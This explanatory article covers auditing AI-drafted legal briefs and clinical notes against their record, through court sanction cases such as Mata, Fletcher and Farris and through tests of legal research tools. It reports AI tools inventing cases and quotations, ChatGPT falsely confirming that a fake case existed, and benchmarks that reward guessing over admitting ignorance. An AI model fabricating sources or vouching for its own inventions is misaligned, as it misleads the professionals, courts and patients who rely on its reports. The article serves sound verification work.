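# Auditing AI-written claims against the record in law and medicine

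## Claims, records and the ways a claim can lack support

Some documents make claims that must be supported by a fixed body of material, called the record. For a legal brief, the record is the published judgments and the papers in the court's file. For a clinical note, it is the patient's chart and what happened in the consultation, and for a regulatory filing, it is the studies cited. Many professionals now draft such documents with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the drafts read well but contain judgments that no court issued, quotations that nobody wrote or findings that no doctor made.

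A right answer is enough for most questions, but in documentary work it must also follow from a named record that a reader can open and compare. A judge who already agrees with a lawyer's conclusion still needs an authority to base the ruling on, and the next doctor who opens a chart may act on the allergy line without asking the patient again. A professional also signs the document and is responsible for it, regardless of what produced the first draft. Courts have begun to state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A judge who suspects an invented authority can issue a show-cause order, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions.

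### An argument about chairs and a note about an earache

In an invented dispute, a furniture maker delivered forty chairs to a hotel, the hotel complained of loose joints and refused to pay, and the maker sued. The maker's lawyer argues that the court in *Marsh v. Oakley* (made up for this example) held that a buyer who keeps goods for thirty days without complaint has accepted them. The lawyer adds that the delivery slip in the case file is dated 3 March and that the hotel's first complaint is a letter of 20 April, and concludes that the hotel accepted the chairs and owes the price.

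Each of these statements is a claim, which means that a reader can check it on its own against the record. The rule from *Marsh v. Oakley* and the dates from the file are intermediate claims, because they are steps towards the conclusion. The reader can check the rule against the case law and the dates against the file, and an error in either weakens the conclusion.

In the medical example, a man comes to a clinic with earache. The clinic uses an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The draft includes no known drug allergies, a red and bulging right eardrum, and a prescription for amoxicillin, an antibiotic of the penicillin family, to treat a middle-ear infection. The allergy history and the examination are the intermediate claims, and the prescription is the conclusion.

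Both documents can go wrong in the same six ways.

| Failure | In the brief | In the clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | No court ever decided *Marsh v. Oakley* | The note cites an allergy clinic's letter, and the chart holds no such letter |
| A real source with an invented quotation | The judgment is real, but the sentence in quotation marks is not in it | The letter is real, but the words "tolerates penicillin" are not in it |
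| A real source misdescribed | The court treated thirty days' silence as one factor among several | The letter clears the man for a different family of antibiotics |
| An invented fact about the case or patient | The file holds no letter of 20 April; the hotel wrote on 10 March | Nobody asked about allergies, yet the note has "no known drug allergies" |
| An inference written up as an observation | "The manager inspected the chairs on arrival", when the file holds only a signature on a slip | The man described pain and muffled hearing; the doctor never looked in the ear |
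| An omission | The lawyer leaves out a logged telephone complaint of 5 March | The man mentioned a rash after penicillin in childhood; the note leaves it out |

A claim is grounded when the record that the document relies on supports it. It is fabricated when the source, quotation or fact it presents is not in the record, and misgrounded when it cites a real source that does not support it. An omission is something important in the record that the document leaves out.

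Computer scientists often use "grounded" more loosely, for text that is faithful to the documents the system received. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, uses the stricter legal sense, in which an answer that faithfully summarises a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded.

No standard classification of unsupported claims exists yet. According to UNC Law Library, courts tend to recognise plain cases, such as a fake judgment or a fake quotation from a real one, and a trickier group of "inaccuracies" in which a filing misstates the law. The legal database Lexis plans to label suspect citations under four headings: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quotation, and a fictional holding. All four concern sources of law, so a made-up date in the case file fits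 none of them. On the medical side, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) pairs a classification of errors in AI summaries with a separate assessment of the harm those errors could do. All seven researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company. The separation makes sense because an invented allergy history and an invented remark about the weather are the same kind of error, but only the false allergy history can put a patient in hospital.

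### A false step under a sound-looking conclusion

Suppose the only fault in the clinical note is the allergy line. Amoxicillin is an ordinary choice for a middle-ear infection and would be right for most patients, so a senior doctor who compares the drug with the diagnosis will find nothing to object to. But the prescription is dangerous for this patient because of the allergy line two lines above it, which nobody has a reason to doubt.

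An unsupported citation in the brief is even harder to notice when the conclusion is true. Perhaps the hotel does owe the money, and another judgment lays down the rule that the lawyer credited to *Marsh v. Oakley*. Magesh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The Constitution does protect that right, as the Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but *Miranda* is about the police questioning of suspects. A reviewer who knows the law and reads for the conclusion will miss the error.

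Checking only the conclusion is therefore a weak test, and so is confirming that each listed source exists. In a step-level audit, someone instead checks every intermediate claim against the record.

### Existence, quotation and support

An auditor can put three tests to a claim, in rising order of difficulty. The existence check establishes whether the source is real. For a judgment, the auditor searches a legal database and confirms that the name, citation number, court and date all match. The number alone can mislead, because the databases Lexis and Westlaw have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case that shares its citation, as UNC Law Library notes. In June 2023 both also carried the text of an invented judgment for a few days, because a judge had attached a copy to an opinion sanctioning the lawyers who relied on it.

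The quotation check tests whether the source contains the quoted words. Searching the full text is usually enough to establish this, but it does not show whose words they are. A sentence in a judgment may be the court's summary of the losing side's argument, or part of a dissenting judge's opinion.

The support check tests whether the source bears out the claim, and someone has to read the source to do it. Magesh and colleagues describe the work as opening the cited source, understanding it, assessing its authority, and comparing it with the proposition it is supposed to support. They consider the errors that only this check catches potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to see. In one of their examples, an AI tool answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The answer was wrong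 because it relied on a passage in that case describing an older case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

The same tests apply in the clinic, with the chart and the consultation transcript in place of the database. None of them detects omissions. The childhood rash mentioned in the consultation was left out of the note, so an auditor who checks the note line by line will not find it. To find it, the auditor has to work from the record to the note and decide which of the things said in the consultation were important enough to include.

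That decision depends on the review standard, the instruction that defines what a reviewer should count as an error. Suppose a doctor sees a red eardrum but says nothing aloud, and the software's note reports it. The finding is true, but the transcript doesn't mention it. One standard would count that line as an error because the software had no basis for it, while another would accept it once the doctor confirmed it. Two reviewers could therefore follow their instructions and still count different numbers of errors in the same note. The same question arises when the reviewer is a model judge, a language model that receives a claim and a passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim. A model judge is cheap enough to run on every sentence, but it is also a language model and can make mistakes of its own.

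### Why language models fabricate

Fabricated or false output is usually called hallucination, and one well-developed account of it is statistical. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this training produces errors even if every statement in the collection is true. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got a different wrong date on each of three attempts. A case citation is much like a birthday, since nothing about a dispute predicts the volume and page where a publisher prints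 the judgment.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Of ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be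 right. The same team, mostly at OpenAI, repeated the argument in Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises two other accounts. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The other attributes hallucination to training on human approval, since human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai's team rejects the idea that fabrication is inevitable, because a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never fabricates. The disagreement seems to depend on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. In a brief or a clinical note it usually should not, because a lawyer, for example, can fill a gap they can see but will not notice one hidden by a fabrication.

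The main available remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Fabrication falls because the model no longer has to produce the citation from memory, but it does not stop. The search may fetch the wrong document, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether a judgment applies in a given place and year. The model may also follow a general rule that was common in its training text instead of the special rule in the retrieved document. And when the search finds nothing useful, the model still tends to guess.

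Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a tool of this design, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case by a different judge, probably because a party in it was named Luther. Without retrieval, the tool would probably have invented a case. Instead, it gave a false description of a real one, which passes the existence check. Better search helps an AI scribe even less, because the scribe already has the consultation to work from. Its characteristic error is to depart from the text it was given, and Kalai and colleagues note that search may not help with such errors.

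Models still differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm reports the share that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

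These percentages cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42% and comes to about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply about 65 right and 17 wrong per hundred, so it answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The figures also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor.

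The questions test general knowledge. Some concern law and health, but the model answers them from memory, with no case file or chart to work from. A low rate is a good sign in a drafting tool, but it doesn't measure how often the tool makes errors in briefs or clinical notes. The firm's version of a legal benchmark built by the company Harvey is closer to a test of drafting from records. It checks each document a model produces against the task's source documents, and work with even one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

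### Two meanings of "reasoning"

Checking an AI system's reasoning can mean checking the written argument or the process inside the model that produced it. A step-level audit checks only the written argument. Whether *Marsh v. Oakley* supports the rule it is cited for would have the same answer if a human lawyer had reached the conclusion on a hunch and looked for authorities afterwards. The process inside the model is a very long series of numerical operations, and there is no case file or chart to compare it with.

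*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A reviewer might use such a signal to decide which claims to check first, but would still have to open the court judgment to check them.

Many recent models blur the distinction by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint part of one such text, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 goes through "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter to count the Ds. Anyone can check those lines against the spelling, as an auditor would check a brief against the case law. That check does not show whether the model used those lines to reach its answer.

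## Court sanctions: from invented cases to invented quotations

The first AI-written brief to draw wide attention cited cases that did not exist. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022 over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because a two-year time limit had passed. Mata's lawyers replied on 1 March 2023, citing judgments in which courts had supposedly paused that limit because an airline was bankrupt. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had asked ChatGPT for cases that supported this argument. Peter LoDuca, who signed it, read it for style but did not open any of the cases.

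Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases and told the court two weeks later that they could not find most of them, listing seven by name. The court ran its own search, failed to find several, and ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies of nine decisions. They filed text for eight. Much of Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) describes what he found when he checked that text.

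*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, for example, was supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Its docket number and its volume and page number belonged to other cases. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. One of the three judges named on it sat on a different appeals court. The text starts with a claim over one passenger's death and then switches, without explanation, to a claim by another passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. A second invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

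Published counts of the invented cases differ. The lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had made up six decisions, and six is the safest figure. A 2026 appeals court opinion gives seven. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions on such material, lists ten fabrications, although the accompanying description reads "at least six". The seventh is probably *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which Mata's lawyers could not find when the judge asked for it. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, under a different citation and on a different question, so it could be counted either as an invented case or as a real case misdescribed. The ten may be the six plus four nonexistent cases cited in the fake *Varghese* opinion.

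Schwartz had tried to check that *Varghese* existed. He could not find the full text but relied on the case anyway, thinking it might be unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was and that Westlaw and LexisNexis carried it. That answer could not verify the case, because it came from the same model and not from the record. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of how they behaved after Avianca's warning. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

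*Mata* already involved invented quotations, the main problem in the appeals court opinions of 2026. The fake *Varghese* opinion attributes a quotation to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. Avianca's lawyers did not need to check the quotation, because *Varghese* itself did not exist.

### Sixteen invented quotations in one brief

Checking that the cited cases existed would have caught little in the reply brief in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Jennifer Walker Elrod, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote the opinion of 18 February 2026, which treats every case in its list of the brief's errors as real. Robert Fletcher had sued a lender and a credit agency over a car loan that he said someone else had taken out in his name. The trial court found that his lawyer,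 Shawn Jaffer, had barely looked into the claim before suing, and it ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees. Jaffer appealed, and Heather Hersh, a colleague at the firm, signed the reply brief.

On 18 December 2025 the court ordered Hersh to show cause, in an order that listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other misrepresentations of law or fact. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to nine different judgments, with four attributed to *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision on legal fees. These quotations are short and sound like things judges write. One of them, supposedly from *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx*, is "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices." A lawyer in the field would probably accept that and read on, and would have to search the judgment for the words to learn that the quotation was invented.

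The sixteenth quotation is falsely attributed to the opponent, the lender Bridgecrest. According to the brief, Bridgecrest conceded that its records came after the complaint but insisted that they "do not retroactively render the claim frivolous". Elrod lists this as one of two false statements about the case's own record. The other is that nobody had ever served a formal motion under Rule 11, the federal rule that makes a lawyer's signature a promise of reasonable inquiry. A party seeking sanctions under Rule 11 must serve its motion on the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. Bridgecrest had followed this procedure, but if it hadn't, Jaffer would have had a strong ground for overturning the award.

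The remaining four misrepresentations concern judgments. Hersh's brief describes *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanctions award, but the decision affirmed one. For the other three, the court could not find the stated proposition in the judgment.

Of the 21 false statements, 19 were about the law and two were about the case file. Anyone with access to a legal database and enough time could have caught the 19, but catching the other two required reading the papers in *Fletcher*.

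Hersh's side won the appeal. On 6 January 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside the award against Jaffer, partly because he had not had enough opportunity to defend his investigation and partly because one of the provisions the trial judge used did not cover his conduct. A reviewer who judged the brief by whether its conclusion held up would have passed it even though it contained 21 false statements.

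Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", without mentioning AI. The judges did not find this credible and asked which versions she meant. She named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex. Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have contained a wrong quotation. The court reviewed the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw for each case in the reply brief and found none of the quotations. Casetext, now part of an AI product called CoCounsel, and vLex both generate text with AI, so naming them weakened her account. The court also asked how public sources could have produced errors about the record in Fletcher's own case, and Hersh offered no explanation.

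The words do not appear in those summaries, which rules out three websites as their source but does not identify the software that produced them. The court never established which tool it was, and did not need to, because Hersh was responsible for the brief whatever had drafted it. The judges concluded that AI had written a substantial part of the brief, if not all of it, that Hersh had not verified it, and that she had probably also used AI for her answer to the show-cause order. They ordered her to pay $2,500 and added that the sanction would likely have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming.

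### A file named "CoCounsel Skill Results"

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), John Farris had pleaded guilty in a federal court in Kentucky and was appealing to the Sixth Circuit against a sentencing enhancement, which the trial judge had applied because of his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed the main brief as a document named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform, so the file name suggested AI use before the judges checked any of the cases cited. They then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them, although the sources are real. One was attributed to the official commentary to the federal Sentencing Guidelines, and the others to two of the court's own decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*.

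The judges also searched other relevant authorities for the same or similar wording. This check is useful because a lawyer who honestly mixed up two sources would still have copied a real sentence. The judges found none, so a mix-up or copying error looked unlikely.

The *Washington* citation shows what each of the three checks can catch. According to Howe's brief, the court had itself reversed role enhancements on similar facts. The brief quoted *Washington* as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient".

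*Washington* passes the existence check. It is a 2013 Sixth Circuit decision that begins on page 975 of the volume the brief cites. The name, number, court and year all match, and the case concerns the right sentencing provision. An assistant who only looked up each citation in a database would mark this one as correct.

The quotation check fails because the words the brief attributes to page 985 are not on that page or anywhere else in the decision.

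The citation also fails the support check, and by a wider margin. Howe offered *Washington* as a precedent in his client's favour, but the court in that case upheld the enhancement, so the prosecution could cite the decision against his client.

The quotation check would have caught this citation, but only because the sentence was in quotation marks. If it had been a paraphrase, there would have been no quotation to search for, and the account of the holding would still have been false. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a Delaware lawyer removed fabricated quotation marks from a brief but left the false propositions of law in place.

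The brief's error about *Anthony* is harder to catch. According to the brief, the court vacated an enhancement because there was no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone. The court did vacate it, but on a narrow point about how to count for that particular enhancement, and the defendant had conceded being a director and supervisor. A reviewer who checks only whether the court vacated the enhancement will miss the error. To find it, the reviewer has to check the stated reason as well, which means reading enough of the judgment to learn why the court ruled as it did.

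On 23 February 2026 the court ordered Howe to explain. He said that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on that draft for six hours, and the office repeated the process for the reply brief. He admitted that the AI had produced all three quotations, and that he had misdescribed both decisions because he had not properly verified the draft. The court accepted that the authorities were real but held that this did not excuse him. It also cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as a warning that tools from trusted legal publishers make such errors too.

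The court denied Howe payment for the appeal and removed him from the case. It sent its opinion to its own chief judge, who could open disciplinary proceedings, and to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. The clerk locked the old briefs, and Farris's new lawyer had to write replacements. The opinion did not decide the question of the sentence, so Farris, who had no part in Howe's conduct, had to wait longer.

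### The show-cause order as an audit

A show-cause order threatens punishment, but its demands can also work as an audit. In *Farris*, the court told Howe to supply a copy of every authority cited in both briefs, from Westlaw or LexisNexis, and to discuss any discrepancy between the real text and what he had filed. It also asked who wrote the briefs, whether the writer had used generative AI, how anyone had checked the citations, and whether AI had played a part in his trial court filings.

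Naming the databases closes a gap exposed in *Mata*. Castel had also asked for copies, but he received text from ChatGPT in an affidavit that described it as "only what is made available by online database" without saying which database. The Sixth Circuit's demand for every authority also extends the check beyond the three quotations that the judges happened to notice. Having to list the discrepancies makes the lawyer do the comparison he should have done before filing.

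The questions about process can suggest where else to look for errors, which is presumably why the court asked about the trial-court filings. Howe answered that his office had acquired CoCounsel only after those proceedings ended. Knowing that an assistant ran the software does not show whether *Washington* supports a claim.

It also helps to ask for particular documents, because their absence is then clear however much else is filed. A federal court in Ohio gave Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, until September 2025 to produce four cases that her opponent, the city of Cleveland, said did not exist. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). At a hearing she offered three other cases, with slightly different names or from different years and courts, before she confirmed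 that she had used AI and could not find the originals.

As an audit, the order has two weaknesses. A court issues it only after someone becomes suspicious, so it cannot find errors in a brief that nobody has questioned. It also relies on the lawyer's account, which can be very unreliable, as Hersh's first answer shows. The judges in *Fletcher* had to ask a second round of questions and do their own searches to get past that answer. Few courts would have time to do that for many briefs, and the Sixth Circuit counts the time its judges spent on Howe's among the harms he caused.

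### When the opponent does not look

Courts do not normally expect to check every citation themselves. They rely on the opposing party, which has a motive to find errors and a chance to point them out. That worked in *Mata* and in Cleveland, where the city reported the four missing cases about two weeks after Arleesha Wilson filed her brief.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (N.D. Miss. 2026), lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, had sued the Mississippi city over unpaid legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock listed six citations to invented cases in three filings, four from the city's lawyers and two from Withers's. The court discovered the problem when it reviewed the briefs and could not locate the cases. The four lawyers involved first learned that their filings contained invented cases from the show-cause order of 10 December 2025.

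In November the city asked the court to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and its supporting memorandum cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, which does not exist. Withers's lawyers had every reason to attack the city's authorities when they wrote their opposition, and one search would have given them a strong argument. They did not expose *Miller*, and their opposition cited two more invented cases.

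The explanation is probably that a lawyer who does not open the cases in her own brief is unlikely to open those in her opponent's. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted for Withers, and Kathryn Williams, who drafted for the city, had both used AI tools without verifying the output. Each had a Mississippi lawyer as co-counsel, and neither co-counsel reviewed the filings that carried their signatures. If that explanation is right, an opponent is least likely to catch errors when neither side has verified its AI output, and that will happen more often as more lawyers draft with AI.

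More careful opponents can miss errors too. In a 2025 Social Security appeal, the District of Arizona found faulty citations in the opening brief during its own review, after the Social Security Administration had already filed its response. In *Fletcher*, the opponents had little opportunity to object because a reply brief is normally the last brief filed before an appeals court decides.

Aycock had identified citations that did not lead to a real case, but the list was also incomplete. After the show-cause order, Shauncey Ridgeway, Withers's Mississippi lawyer, had every proposition and citation in her side's filings in that court checked line by line. The resulting chart showed misstatements of law in several other filings, a fake quotation, and a second appearance of one of the invented cases.

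Williams at first argued that she had not broken Rule 11 because her legal propositions were correct. She dropped that argument at the hearing but still stressed that she had not misrepresented the law. According to Berman (2026), in *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out*, Judge Aycock found this irrelevant and quoted an earlier decision that called such correctness "a stroke of pure luck". The earlier court had reasoned that reducing sanctions for lawyers who turned out to be right would tempt those who already feel sure of their conclusion to use AI without checking. Aycock went further and treated the argument as an aggravating factor.

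Williams's point has some merit, because a judge who relies on a true rule with a false source will at least not misstate the law. But the judge can't tell from the brief whether the rule is true, and has to redo the research to find out.

### What courts have imposed

Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, referred them for discipline, and barred the two drafters from appearing in the district for two years. The fines were $3,500 for Kathleen Wilson, $2,500 for Williams and $1,000 for each of the two local lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. The lawyers' clients also lost a trial date in March.

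Other sanctions have been harsher. In December 2025 Aycock had ordered another lawyer to pay more than $20,000 and take a training course, Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reported. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the opponents' costs. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers on 3 June 2026 in *LNU v. Blanche*.

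The size of the penalty does not track the number of errors. Hersh paid $2,500 for 21 false statements, while Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm paid $5,000 for six invented decisions. Candour clearly matters, since both the *Mata* and *Fletcher* opinions indicate that an early admission would have changed the outcome. But Howe admitted everything at the first opportunity and still lost the case and the fee.

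Judges also consider whether the conduct is repeated. Kathleen Wilson apologised to Aycock at a hearing on 20 January 2026, but in mid-March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. That court sanctioned her in April, and Aycock noted the repetition as a serious concern.

The Supreme Court of Ohio imposed one of the heaviest penalties on 24 November 2026, when it suspended Arleesha Wilson indefinitely. Her dishonesty about four invented cases was one of several grounds, so the suspension does not show what courts usually impose for such cases alone. A federal court had already imposed a $7,500 penalty in October 2025 for those four cases and for her misrepresentation of seven others. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. In one of them, a couple in a dispute over a roof had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against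 her. She owed more than $647,000 in total and, at the time of her disciplinary hearing, had paid none of the court-ordered penalties.

### How many cases, and what the count leaves out

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It held 116 cases from 12 countries that May, when Willison (2025) linked to it in a blog post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*. By the end of the year there were about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reported the newest figure, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

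The total keeps rising, but the number of new cases per quarter has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. In February, when the same database listed 239 cases of hallucination by American lawyers, Elrod cited it to say that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin now largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

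That may well be right, though the size of the fall is uncertain. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin must have added some 230 older cases after that, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Decisions also lag behind the filings that cause them. Hersh filed her reply brief about five months before the sanction, so the figures for autumn 2026 partly reflect how lawyers were using AI in the spring.

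Charlotin deliberately limits his count to cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, though he makes an exception for some decisions in which a court discussed AI use without confirming it. Lee (2026) keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 cases in October. That list includes both suspected and confirmed cases, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

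The database lacks many errors, either because nobody noticed them or because no court wrote about them. The unnoticed errors probably include more misdescribed holdings than invented cases, because an invented case is much easier to spot. Even when someone notices a false citation, the lawyer may withdraw it before any ruling, or the parties may settle. A judge may also ignore a doubtful authority and decide on other grounds. Coverage also depends on access to court documents, which is why Charlotin considers it strongest for the United States.

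The same bias affects what the database shows about types of error. Elrod writes that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. But Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were still the most common type in the data up to mid-December 2025, though misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Both findings can be true, since courts may be encountering more of the subtle errors while still catching, and writing about, more of the crude ones.

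The entries also don't represent lawyers in general, since most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). These people often can't afford a lawyer and may face opponents who can and who will check their citations, so their errors are perhaps more likely to surface than a law firm's. The number of decisions is a poor measure of the number of false claims, since *Fletcher* alone contains 21.

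Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The 2,334 cases are few compared with all the documents that lawyers and litigants file in a year. But nobody has checked the rest of those documents, so the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate for lawyers who use AI or for the tools they use.

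## Tests of legal research tools and citation checkers

To find out how often a tool errs, researchers have to ask it a fixed set of questions and check every answer. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, did this in spring 2024 with three products from the two companies that dominate American legal research, and published the results in a journal in 2025. They tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw: AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation.

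### The Stanford test of 2024

The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that it could not choose questions by their results. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation material. Another 70 depended on place or time, for example because a later court had overruled a precedent. Thirty were about plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise that a good tool should correct.

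People with legal expertise then used a written standard to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They also marked each correct answer as grounded, misgrounded or, if it cited no source for its key claims, ungrounded. The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. Another trained reader marked 48 of the answers again without seeing the first marks and agreed on 85.4% of them.

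Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Many of those answers were incomplete because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations. All three products hallucinated less often than OpenAI's GPT-4, which the team tested without a database for comparison.

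These rates are the share of answers that contained at least one false statement. Answers from AI-Assisted Research averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain one. The share of its individual statements that were false must have been well below 33%, but the study did not measure it.

A check that only confirms that a cited case exists would miss many of the errors. AI-Assisted Research stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying fraudulent loans. In another answer, it said a court had recognised users' rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. Lexis+ AI presented a California precedent as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

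AI-Assisted Research sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which makes the claim especially hard to audit. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes its text first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If they are right, a safety feature removes the source from the claims that most need checking.

### What the vendors said

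LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Much of the dispute is about what "hallucination" means. When LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the test, it said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This promise holds only if it means that each link opens a real document, whereas the study also tested whether the document supports the claim. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet LexisNexis's standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 judgment on school segregation. Thomson Reuters used the word less consistently. One of its executives seemed to apply it only to invented authorities, and another applied it to any answer that sounds plausible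 but is completely false.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only one of the company's tools, Ask Practical Law AI. The company granted access after those results appeared, and AI-Assisted Research then had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal research tools.

Magesh and colleagues anticipate the fair objection that their questions were harder than a lawyer's ordinary ones. They answer that lawyers need research most when a question is hard, and that only the vendors know what users ask. They do not offer the rates they report as an estimate for all legal queries. Trick questions do not explain the results, since the tools were most accurate on the questions with a false premise.

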